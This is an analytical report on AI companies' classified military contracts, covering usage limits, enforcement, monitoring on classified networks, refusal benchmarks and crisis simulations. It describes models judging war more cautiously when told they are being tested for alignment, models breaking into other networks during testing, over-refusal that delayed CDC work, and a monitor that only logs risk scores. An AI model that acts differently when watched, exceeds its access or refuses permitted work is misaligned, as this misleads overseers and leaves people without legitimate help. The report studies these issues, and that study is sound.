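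In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) point to the phrase "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law". "Applicable" law would ordinarily mean the law that applies at the time. Tillipman thinks outsiders cannot tell how the freeze on the law works without the full agreement, and an unpublished clause may settle the matter. Even then, OpenAI would have frozen a directive that allows autonomous weapons after review and lets the deputy secretary waive most of that review when the military need is urgent.

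### Surveillance and the March amendment

The original surveillance terms barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information". An agency could argue that its monitoring was constrained, or that location records bought from a data broker were no longer private. The terms also barred domestic law enforcement except where permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of soldiers as police, and other laws.

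After a public backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language to their contract on 2 March that forbids the military to "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon also accepted that this covers deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. This was a real improvement and addressed the example Amodei had used to argue against relying on existing law. OpenAI also said it had been assured that the National Security Agency and other Pentagon intelligence agencies would not use its services without a new agreement, but the contract language it quoted did not include that assurance.

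Tillipman sees two remaining problems. The new restriction begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", which could mean it prohibits only what the government thinks those laws prohibit. The word "intentionally" could exempt information about Americans that the military finds while looking for something else. If an analyst asks a model to map a foreign suspect's contacts and the answer includes a hundred Americans, the Pentagon could call the result incidental. OpenAI didn't publish a definition of "domestic surveillance" or a rule for handling such results, both of which would help.

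### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier deal for classified work, including Anthropic's. It mainly argues that the agreement's wording is only one of several protections. The models run in the cloud, not on weapons or other devices in the field, OpenAI keeps control of its safeguards, and employees with security clearances remain involved. OpenAI says other developers had reduced their models' guardrails and relied mostly on usage policies. It also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI lab and to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic.

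If OpenAI's safeguards can block a forbidden use, they offer more protection than a contract term the company could cite only afterwards. Tillipman says they may be the most meaningful protection in the deal, but she also notes a conflict in the contract. If a safeguard blocks a use that "all lawful purposes" allows, the published terms do not specify which prevails. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and that he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them".

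Critics also object that they cannot check the terms. In March The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI had released only "snippets" and was asking the public to trust Altman, Trump and Hegseth. The outlet later obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a lawsuit. An amendment dated 27 February lets OpenAI's engineers work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section.

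That section could contain the protections OpenAI describes, or much weaker ones. The documents also don't reliably show what the parties signed. One version contained a request for "minimal refusal rates", a phrase that OpenAI says it rejected and that the signed agreement leaves out. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a government lawyer confirmed this version was the signed one, then retracted that hours later. OpenAI maintains that its signed agreement reflects all its published red lines.

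### Google and the other suppliers

Google followed in late April with an agreement that gives the Pentagon access to its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". According to a passage that The Next Web quotes, the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance of Americans. The passage applies the same wording to autonomous weapons, among whose functions it counts the choice of targets, and it ends with the condition "without appropriate human oversight and control".

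Google's passage mentions target selection, which OpenAI's published sentence on weapons does not, but it is weaker in other respects. A supplier's description of what its product is "intended for" is not a promise from the customer, and lawyers generally read "should" as advice and "shall" as a duty. The closing words may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case the passage would allow mass surveillance of Americans as long as someone oversees it appropriately.

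OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its safeguards, whereas Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to reporting summarised in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that Google "can't veto usage" and relied on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". A Google spokesperson replied that the company remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The spokesperson described Google's position accurately but did not address Turner's point about enforcement.

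On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with Google, OpenAI and five other companies. It described all the agreements with the phrase "lawful operational use" and said that having several suppliers would prevent "AI vendor lock", according to PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute*. The phrase shows which principle the Pentagon wanted the public to see in every deal, although OpenAI's and Google's terms differ.

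### Who can enforce the terms

Because a contract binds only its parties, outsiders can seldom enforce one. An American whom the military monitored unlawfully might sue under the Constitution or a surveillance statute, but probably not under OpenAI's agreement. The employees and users whose protests led to the March amendment cannot enforce it either. Enforcement therefore falls to the supplier, whose position depends on the type of contract.

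A developer that sells through a prime contractor usually has a commercial licence with that contractor, and can sue it or end the licence under ordinary contract law. The developer's usage policy binds the military only if the government has accepted the same terms. Federal purchasing rules often allow this for commercial software when the terms are consistent with federal law. If the prime contractor has promised the Pentagon "any lawful use" but its licence forbids some lawful uses, it would have to break or renegotiate one of the two agreements.

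Standard procurement contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for purchases. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* explains that defence contracts of this type must include a disputes clause, which requires the supplier to "proceed diligently with performance" until the dispute is over. The supplier must also obey the contracting officer, the official in charge of the contract, whose decision on a claim is final unless the supplier appeals in time. A supplier that stopped work would probably be in serious breach, and the government would record this in the performance file that officials consult before awarding new contracts. For these reasons, Trope thinks Google probably could not have stopped work on Project Maven in 2018, even if it had wanted to. Google finished the contract and declined to seek another.

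Congress lets the Pentagon sign "other transaction" agreements, especially for prototypes, that are exempt from most of those rules. Anthropic's $200 million agreement from July 2025 was one. OpenAI did not disclose what kind of contract it signed in February, but Biddle reports that the document he obtained expanded OpenAI's 2025 prototype deal. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports that Google's classified access is also an amendment to an existing $200 million contract. OpenAI and Google therefore probably have other transaction agreements too.

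If so, the standard disputes law does not apply, and the parties have only the procedures they negotiated. This could help a supplier, because it has no automatic duty to keep working during a dispute. But it could also leave the supplier without a dispute procedure if its lawyers did not ask for one, and they had little time to ask in a deal that took only a few days.

OpenAI's stated remedy for a breach is to end the contract. Tillipman objects that by then the military has already used the model in the forbidden way, and that the government might refuse to let a supplier leave if commanders depend on its product. The usual alternative is to claim damages, but OpenAI would struggle to show that the Pentagon's surveillance of other people had caused it a financial loss. American courts also rarely order the government to perform a contract as written.

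A supplier that wants a better remedy has to negotiate it before signing. It could ask for notice of new kinds of use, access to usage records, a right to suspend one disputed use while the rest continues, and a deadline for senior officials to answer a complaint. Such terms would most naturally go in the "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's agreement, which the government blacked out.

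## Which limits still work inside a classified network?

A classified network is a government computer system for secret information, closed to the public internet and generally to the companies whose products run on it. A supplier can enforce a contract only if it learns of a breach, and it usually cannot check for one on such a network, so much depends on limits that work without its help. The August 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes training, safeguards and a usage policy as three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Claude Gov, the national security version, which the Pentagon used from March 2025 until the autumn of 2026, has only parts of this protection.

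### What is left in Claude Gov

A model keeps its training wherever it runs, so Claude Gov can still refuse requests, but Anthropic advertised that its government models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". This is sensible insofar as an intelligence agency needs a model that will work with secret documents. Anthropic said Claude Gov had passed the same safety testing as other Claude models, but its announcement gave no refusal rates for Claude Gov or the other models.

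The Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it. If a version refused too often, officials could keep the old one and ask Anthropic for a better one. The Pentagon therefore had a chance to find and reject any refusal before an analyst encountered it.

Claude Gov has much weaker safeguards than the public version, where some can intervene as harmful activity happens. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor cannot block a request or change the model's answer, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. The scores could still help an investigator later if someone in the government keeps them and wants to look at them.

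The usage policy's bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans depend on the contract alone. Training a model to enforce the surveillance ban would be hard because surveillance consists largely of ordinary office tasks. Matching a name with an address is the same work whether the person is a foreign officer or an American student, and the model usually can't check the analyst's legal authority.

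Anthropic may have wanted a way to hear about difficult cases in advance. Under Secretary Emil Michael said in a court declaration that the company's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 to call in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic would have learned of the military's plans this way only if the military chose to call. The arrangement could also have left a commander waiting for Anthropic's answer during an operation, which is a fair objection to it. The District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

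Because Anthropic can change Claude only by training a replacement, the military need not fear sudden changes, but the company also can't tighten a delivered model after learning of misuse. Its influence returns with the next version, as a federal appeals court stressed in September when it wrote that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). (A later section covers what the two courts made of these facts.)

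### One analyst's request

In February 2026, Anthropic listed intelligence analysis among the Pentagon's uses of Claude. Suppose an analyst asks Claude to use location records that the government bought from a data broker to find the home address and recent movements of everyone whose phone was near a protest in Chicago. Anthropic would probably call this mass surveillance of Americans, but a government lawyer might consider it lawful.

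The analyst types the question into Palantir's software on the classified network. Administrators can limit which records each user may open, and this is the first control that could stop the request. If the analyst has access, the software gathers the records and sends them to Claude with the question. The monitor gives the prompt a risk score and stores it, but even the highest score doesn't delay the request.

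Claude then answers or refuses. This is the only step at which anything Anthropic built can block the analyst, and a refusal depends on whether the model connects a list of phones and addresses with surveillance. If Claude answers, Palantir's software displays the result, and the analyst can pass it on.

The analyst's supervisors can ask to see the work and order the analyst to stop. Pentagon administrators can read the prompts and answers if the system keeps them, and Palantir's staff may also be able to if their contract and clearances allow it. An inspector general or a congressional committee could demand the same records months later, but would first need a reason to suspect a problem.

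Anthropic can do none of this because its part in the deployment ended when it handed over the model. Secrecy alone does not explain the limitation, since the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

### The public service and the CDC

If a member of the public uploaded the same records to Claude's public service, Anthropic's safeguards could flag or block the request at once, and its staff could then investigate and close the account. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes a case in which Anthropic blocked a researcher's request for help with a grant proposal to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and more dangerous. Anthropic later discovered that the researchers had reached Claude through another company's platform, which got around regional restrictions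 and automatically sent rejected prompts to a different AI model.

According to Common Dreams, Anthropic closed the accounts even though it found no concrete case of a scientist with bad intentions and accepted that the work might have led to vaccines or cures. The company also uses safeguards for purposes other than preventing accidents and attacks. Fortune (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the safeguards keep Claude from helping to optimise chips developed by America's adversaries.

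This caution can hinder legitimate government work, as it did in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Public health officials have to ask about dangerous pathogens, so their ordinary questions can look like those a public model should refuse. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem after learning of it. An email from the company's negotiations with the Pentagon that winter still described the matter as "almost resolved".

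The Pentagon's lawyers cited the incident repeatedly in the lawsuit. The District Court saw no evidence that the CDC thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or carelessly, or that the agency was unhappy with the solution. But the lawyers had a point about the harm refusals can do. A refusal that delays an epidemiologist's report by a day might delay a warning to troops if it happened in a military headquarters. The CDC's problem ended only because Anthropic found out about it. On a classified network, the company can't see whether its model is refusing good requests or answering bad ones, so a fault lasts until someone in the government reports it.

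### The arrangement OpenAI described

OpenAI says it kept more control in its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon by deploying through the cloud, running its own safeguards and involving staff with security clearances. According to OpenAI, the safeguards include classifiers, programs that sort requests by whether they look permissible. The company can update these classifiers, and says the arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. Cleared engineers help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers stay "in the loop".

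The table compares this arrangement with Anthropic's two.

| | Claude's public service | Claude Gov at the Pentagon | OpenAI's classified deployment, by its own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals from training | Yes | Yes, but fewer for classified material | Yes, because OpenAI supplies no model without safety training |
| Safeguards | Detect harmful use and can block it | Record a risk score | OpenAI runs and updates them |
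| Can the supplier see requests? | Yes, when investigating misuse | No | Enough to verify its red lines |
| Can the supplier stop a user? | Yes, by blocking requests or closing the account | No | Possibly through its safeguards, otherwise by ending the contract |

If the analyst with the protest records used OpenAI's system, a classifier might stop the request or flag it for a cleared employee. Neither could happen with Claude Gov, so OpenAI's arrangement is an improvement if it works as described.

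The size of the improvement depends on details that OpenAI left out of its announcement. Researchers "in the loop" might review suspicious requests the same day, or they might only advise on the next version of the safeguards. OpenAI didn't say whether they can see or halt individual prompts. A cleared employee who discovers a breach may also have no lawful way to describe it to colleagues without clearances, possibly including the executives who would decide whether to end the contract. Microsoft had a similar problem with its staff in Israel.

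OpenAI also argues that cloud deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on the weapon itself. Cloud deployment makes such weapons harder to build but doesn't prevent them. A drone that has to keep attacking after it loses its connection does need a model on board. But Ukrainian operators have steered drones over satellite links for years, and a model in a data centre could in principle send instructions the same way, though less reliably. It could also choose targets for simpler software on the weapon to attack.

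Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to employees that the news site The Information published. He was not a neutral judge, because he wrote the memo on the day the Pentagon cut ties with his company, Anthropic, and made a deal with OpenAI. His description would be accurate if OpenAI dropped or weakened its safeguards whenever the Pentagon insisted, but OpenAI has published nothing that settles whether it would.

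The Pentagon's position was inconsistent. Michael justified excluding Anthropic partly by saying that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", but the District Court found that Anthropic had no such access to a deployed model. OpenAI says it can update its classifiers while the military is using its models, which is much closer to the power Michael feared.

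### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

The disputed contract document that Biddle obtained, numbered P00003, shows that the Pentagon wanted models that would seldom refuse. It lists work on "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables, and defines these as models designed for national security with "minimal refusal rates". In a separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to a version of the contract with the same number. OpenAI insists that it did not give the Pentagon models with their "guardrails off".

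OpenAI denies agreeing to the phrase and says the document appears to be an early Pentagon draft. But The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of the released files was marked as a draft. The government lawyer who had called it the signed version withdrew that statement after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to Michael, then suggested the document might be a draft but said he was unsure what it was. Days later the lawyer said it "was not the final version" and promised to send the correct one, but did not say when. Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesperson, said no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase.

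OpenAI is probably right about the text it signed, since the Pentagon now agrees and releasing the final contract would expose a false denial. But both denials concern one phrase, and other wording could have the same effect. The 27 February update, which extended the deal to classified networks, repeats the heading about testing and refining "Mission Models", but the government blacked out all the text under it.

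Heidy Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards on the model being used". A milder reading is that the Pentagon wanted fewer mistaken refusals of the kind the CDC had met, an improvement Anthropic openly offered as a feature of Claude Gov. Correcting only those mistakes would leave in place a refusal of the request from the analyst with the protest records, but pushing the overall refusal rate as low as possible could remove it.

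### How often models refuse military questions

Mistaken refusals are common on some kinds of military question. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in Special Forces, wrote the questions without help from AI. They aimed for realistic questions that soldiers often ask and that a model was likely to refuse.

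The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 answered the most questions, 66.7%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 46.6%, Google's Gemini 3 Flash 42.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 4.2%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused outright most often, at 98.2%. Some models gave vague replies that avoided the question. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned a blank response to 12.8% of the questions, which the researchers attribute to safeguards around the model rather than to its training.

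These rates do not show how often a model would refuse a soldier in everyday work, because the veterans deliberately picked difficult questions. FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes language models for the military and benefits if general-purpose ones look unsuitable. They tested public versions of the models, which cannot distinguish a soldier's question about terrorist tactics from a terrorist's, so some of the refusals that were wrong for the army may have been right for the public.

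Another study got almost the opposite result. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the US rules of engagement and military ethics. The models refused very few. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, which answered only 3.5% of the veterans' questions, scored 94.3% on these, so it must have answered nearly all of them. The content of the questions probably explains the gap. Johns and colleagues asked what the rules say and screened their questions for violence, whereas the veterans asked for the kind of help that safety training teaches models to withhold.

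The few refusals tended to come on serious matters, such as when troops may open fire or how they must treat detainees. Words like "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger some of them, even when the question was about obeying the law. Wrong answers were more common. The best models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, answered 95.4% of questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 81.1% correctly. Many of the models were small or several generations old, so newer ones may do better. Still, an officer may be less likely to consult a military lawyer after a confident wrong answer than after a refusal.

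### How models behave in simulated crises

Answering questions about the rules is also easier than giving good advice under pressure. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The tournament at King's College London lasted 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one.

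Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of simulated accidents, and Claude never did. The models could also make eight kinds of concession, from a minor one to complete surrender, but none ever did, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. If models in real use respond to time pressure in the same way, a military that tests them without it could be surprised by how they behave in a crisis. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may account for some of the difference. The samples are also small. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of the game against its own copy, so a single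 game moves a percentage by seven points.

A more basic weakness of simulations like this is that nothing is at stake. The models may have responded to the prompt by playing a ruthless leader, drawing on novels and war games in their training data. Payne had no human players for comparison, although an earlier study he cites found older models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. His fictional states loosely resembled the Cold War powers. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) instead tests models' legal and moral judgment in conflicts designed to resemble plausible future wars, but these are also simulations. In a real headquarters, a model advises officers who can ignore it, and simulations between models can't show how often they would.

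Telling a model that it is being tested may also change how it behaves. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military casualties, and economic cost. Each model judged every scenario ten times as written and ten times with one sentence added: "You are tested for alignment with human values".

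That sentence lowered the average score from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing to fight. The chance of success had the largest effect on the judgments of 17 models before the sentence was added, and civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12 afterward. Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were deceptive, and notes that the added sentence was unusually blunt and that a single number is a crude measure of judgment.

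The result still matters for the Pentagon's testing, because a model that looks restrained in an obvious test may be less restrained in actual use. The Pentagon's test prompts imitate real work, which should reduce this problem. Officials could check by comparing the test results with the model's later behavior on the classified network, a comparison Anthropic could not make for Claude Gov.

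## What becomes of a company's internal safety review?

Google and Microsoft had staff review risky AI projects, and sometimes stop them, long before their products became an issue in the wars in Gaza and Iran. Both companies still review projects, but their procedures work best on a product they are about to launch or a system they build for one customer. Reviewers catch much less when an army buys general access to a model and decides how to use it.

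### Review at Google and Microsoft

Google began its reviews in 2018, when it adopted the AI principles that excluded weapons. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* describes three levels of review: product teams had their own privacy and safety specialists, review committees examined harder cases, and a council of senior executives settled the hardest. According to Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, any team could ask for advice, and reviewers then weighed benefits against harms and decided whether Google should go ahead.

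Google Cloud, which sells to businesses and governments, had two committees of its own. One reviewed products, and the other, made up of four senior executives who all had to agree, reviewed customers' projects at an early stage. In 2019 the first committee rejected a product for judging creditworthiness because it could disadvantage people by race or gender. The executives later declined many custom projects of the same kind, and Google paused such work altogether.

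But the second committee examined only custom work "beyond our generally available products". A bank that wanted Google to build a credit model needed the four executives' approval, but customers, including armies, could rent a standard tool and do the rest themselves without it.

According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), staff must report a project for special review if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant injury, or restrict human rights. Targeting software would qualify. Specialists then set requirements for each reported project. The team behind a tool that drafts part of a radiology report, for example, responded by keeping the tool off until a radiologist asks for it and requiring the radiologist to approve the draft before it enters a patient's record.

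Microsoft could add that step because it made the product, but it cannot add one to software that an army writes for itself on rented Azure computers. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 450 special reviews between July 2025 and June 2026. Employees who build custom systems for customers submitted about 30% of them, but a customer that builds its own system has no such employee to submit it for review.

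### What the frontier safety frameworks cover

Developers of the most capable models also have frontier safety frameworks. These are written procedures for checking whether a new model could cause severe damage and deciding what protection it needs before release. Under Google DeepMind's framework, staff test models against thresholds for dangers such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes this testing and the company's monitoring for misuse of its consumer products, but does not mention military customers.

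In the versions in force in mid-2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both concentrated on weapons that could kill very large numbers of people and on models that could speed up AI research. OpenAI also tracked cyberattacks. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's policy allowed trusted customers to receive a model with fewer safeguards if other controls gave equal assurance.

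Suppose an officer asks a model to rank buildings by military importance, and the model puts a school near the top because the database lists the school as a barracks. The officer is an authorised user, so this isn't misuse. The model did what the officer asked, so nobody has lost control of it. The error could kill a hundred children and still fall far below OpenAI's threshold. The companies wrote these frameworks for other dangers, and they can reasonably reply that states have their own duty to review weapons. But a state's lawyers may know little about how a particular model fails.

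A test result that is a reason to restrict a public model can make the model more useful to a military customer. Skill at breaking into computer networks is one example, since Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work permitted offensive cyber operations. Microsoft has promised to pause development and deployment if it finds a frontier risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce, according to its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Such a pause could stop the next model but would not remove one that an army had already installed on its own network.

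### What the Pentagon contracts added

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025) said the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps itself. The contract documents The Intercept obtained show the companies also agreed to a continuing exchange of information with the Pentagon.

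Each company would brief officials on its models' performance and likely future uses, and comment on the department's plans for AI. The Pentagon could brief the companies on missions and threats, and give them test data based on military tasks. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies would join tabletop exercises, in which participants play through an imagined situation. Google would also brief officials on how adversaries use AI and lead seminars on "responsible AI".

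This exchange could make the models safer. A developer with military test data can find weaknesses that public tests miss, and an officer who has seen a model fail in an exercise may trust it less in a war. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in armed conflict, is more worried. She describes engineers "working in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. She also says OpenAI and Anthropic proclaimed red lines on autonomous weapons long after signing contracts that mention "autonomous systems". That phrase also covers a self-driving supply truck, so it does not prove that either company crossed its own line, and heavy redactions prevent outsiders from checking.

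The companies also had to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", meaning predictions of the dangers their own future models might pose. The stated aim was to help the department "avoid strategic surprise". These forecasts resemble an internal review, but they leave the decision to the Pentagon, which is the customer, whereas Google's four executives could refuse a deal themselves.

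Under OpenAI's February 2026 amendment, its engineers can work in combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations, where they help government staff install and use the system. An engineer there might be the first OpenAI employee to see a model fail in an operation. But the engineers' main job is to make the system useful, and the released text does not establish whether they may report failures to OpenAI's safety staff.

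The blacked-out "System Oversight" section may answer that question. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified agreements, which may include one.

### Who tests the model

The Pentagon and cloud companies test each new Claude model without Anthropic, which only responds to the department's feedback and requests. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had received only positive feedback from government customers about Claude's performance, apart from the negotiations over usage limits. Claude may have performed well, but a company that receives only positive feedback can't tell whether its model made no serious mistakes or nobody reported them.

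Some official approvals assess how well a system protects data, which has little to do with whether the model gives an intelligence officer good advice. In June 2025, for example, the Pentagon and the General Services Administration authorised Claude for sensitive but unclassified data, at the highest levels of cloud security certification.

A supplier that has the records can check whether anyone has exploited a fault in its product. Outside researchers discovered that attackers could use Microsoft's Copilot assistant to open files without leaving a trace in the usual audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million entries in another set of security logs, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and repaired it. Anthropic could not do a similar search after a failure on a classified network, because the government keeps the records.

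### After the model enters service

Secrecy also limits who can review a problem. Anthropic's facility clearance allows it to support classified projects, but an individual reviewer still needs a personal clearance and a reason to see the material. A safety team could therefore have the right expertise and still be unable to read the prompt that caused a failure.

The Intercept's account of the 2025 contracts describes no duty for the military to report failures to the developer, although the redacted parts could contain one. Suppliers can ask questions, but doing so is risky. In a conversation with another military software vendor during an operation, an Anthropic executive reportedly questioned the use of Claude. Under Secretary Emil Michael later cited this as part of the company's "hostile posture" when he justified declaring it a supply chain risk.

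The District Court could not tell from the record whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the work, had a moral or legal objection, or meant something else. Michael identified no attempt to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. Officials have good reason not to want suppliers second-guessing a mission in progress. But safety reviewers should ask whether a model can do a job, and other suppliers may now hesitate to ask.

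A review can also become outdated when the customer finds a new use for the model. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for giving staff access to AI models, and asked Anthropic to accept all lawful uses. Because the new deployment required new terms, the company had an occasion to reconsider its restrictions, and it dropped most of them and kept two. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the military can move a model from summarising supply reports to ranking targets without a new agreement, so the supplier may never learn that its earlier review no longer covers how the model is used.

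After its outside review, Microsoft promised to reassess its policies when the risk changes. That addresses part of this problem, but the company must still find out that a project has changed.

### The request from an Israeli army address

A former Google employee alleges that the company broke its own rules in 2024 by helping an Israeli military contractor analyse drone footage. The complaint, filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in August 2025, includes internal documents that The Washington Post reviewed for *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026).

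In July 2024 someone using an Israel Defense Forces email address asked Google Cloud's support staff for help making Gemini more reliable at identifying drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. The name on the request matched that of an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology company that the complaint describes as a military contractor. Google's staff suggested solutions and ran internal tests. After several messages, the CloudEx employee said the problem had resolved itself.

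A former Google employee said that the company's ethics review was "robust" for other projects but that "the opposite was true" for Israel and Gaza. Google had not yet dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance at the time. A complaint alleges that Google misled investors by repeating its principles in federal filings.

Google denies breaking them. It says its staff answered a general question with standard help-desk information, as they would for any customer. It also says the account spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI products, which "makes any meaningful usage of AI impossible".

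The spending figure supports Google's claim that this was a small account, but "impossible" is an overstatement. The Post found that Google's video analysis service costs 15 cents a minute after 1,000 free minutes. At that price, $200 would pay for about 22 hours of footage on top of nearly 17 free hours, enough to test a system or search the video from several flights. Google's published principles also had no exception for small customers.

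Still, the documents do not show that Google contributed to an attack. The complaint links the work to Gaza without citing specific evidence, and an army can look for soldiers in drone footage for reasons other than choosing targets. CloudEx and the Israeli military did not respond to the Post. The regulator declined to comment, and such a complaint does not automatically lead to an investigation.

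The request exposes a weakness in the review procedure. Gemini was a standard product, and a support worker would not normally refer a technical question about it to a committee of senior executives. Google may still have had reason to know who the customer was, because the complaint alleges that an employee copied on the first message worked on the Israeli military's account.

Competition added pressure to approve military requests. The Post had earlier reported that Google employees rushed to give Israel's military more access to AI tools in the weeks after Hamas's October 2023 attack. One employee warned colleagues that Israel might turn to Amazon if Google did not approve the defence ministry's requests.

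### The drone contest Google left

Google's reviewers could still affect a military project after the company dropped its pledge on weapons. In early 2026 Google entered a $100 million Pentagon contest for technology that would let a commander direct a swarm of autonomous drones by voice. Its entry advanced, but on 11 February the company told the government it was withdrawing. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports, citing records, that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

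Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing". BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* reports that a spokesperson also said the company wanted to focus on work "where our models are most effective". The timing suggests that the ethics review mattered, though Google may have had several reasons.

Google's classified April agreement instead provides Gemini through an API, which lets the customer's own software send requests to the model. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* distinguishes selling general access to a model from building a specific weapon, which matches the older division between standard products and custom work. Google could tell what the drone contest was for, but it cannot see what the Pentagon asks Gemini on a classified network, where staff may use the model for targeting.

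### Should suppliers judge their own risks?

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to companies forecasting the risks of their own products for the Pentagon, which she calls a conflict of interest. She told The Intercept that the forecasts so far have offered little evidence. In her view, they emphasise an AI arms race and speculative threats to human existence, and this emphasis serves the companies' interests. She also doubts the companies' competence, because OpenAI and Anthropic recently disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing.

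She also objects on democratic grounds. In an interview with Biddle, she said that companies were making decisions in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations", both when their products recommend targets and when they choose the guardrails for a military's model. She wants independent assessors to judge the risks.

The contracts state the opposite, that AI companies have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and can anticipate the next developments. Amodei argued more specifically in a January 2026 email to the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that it was not questioning the military's expertise in running operations. Anthropic feared, for example, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. A tester who did not know of this tendency might never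 look for it.

Developers know things that outsiders don't, which is a good reason to make them disclose their test results and known faults, but a weaker reason to let them decide which risks are acceptable. The network break-ins support both sides, since the companies failed to control their models but reported the failures themselves.

Independent testing is possible when a company grants access. Google says the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the research organisation Apollo Research examined Gemini 3. Microsoft has agreements with the British institute and its American counterpart, whose evaluators can draw on national security expertise. But testing a model for dangerous cyber skills does not measure how often it would mistake a school for a barracks. An independent assessor of military use would also need the prompts, the model's answers and the results of the strikes,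 which only the government can provide for classified operations.

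## What can a government do to a supplier that keeps its limits?

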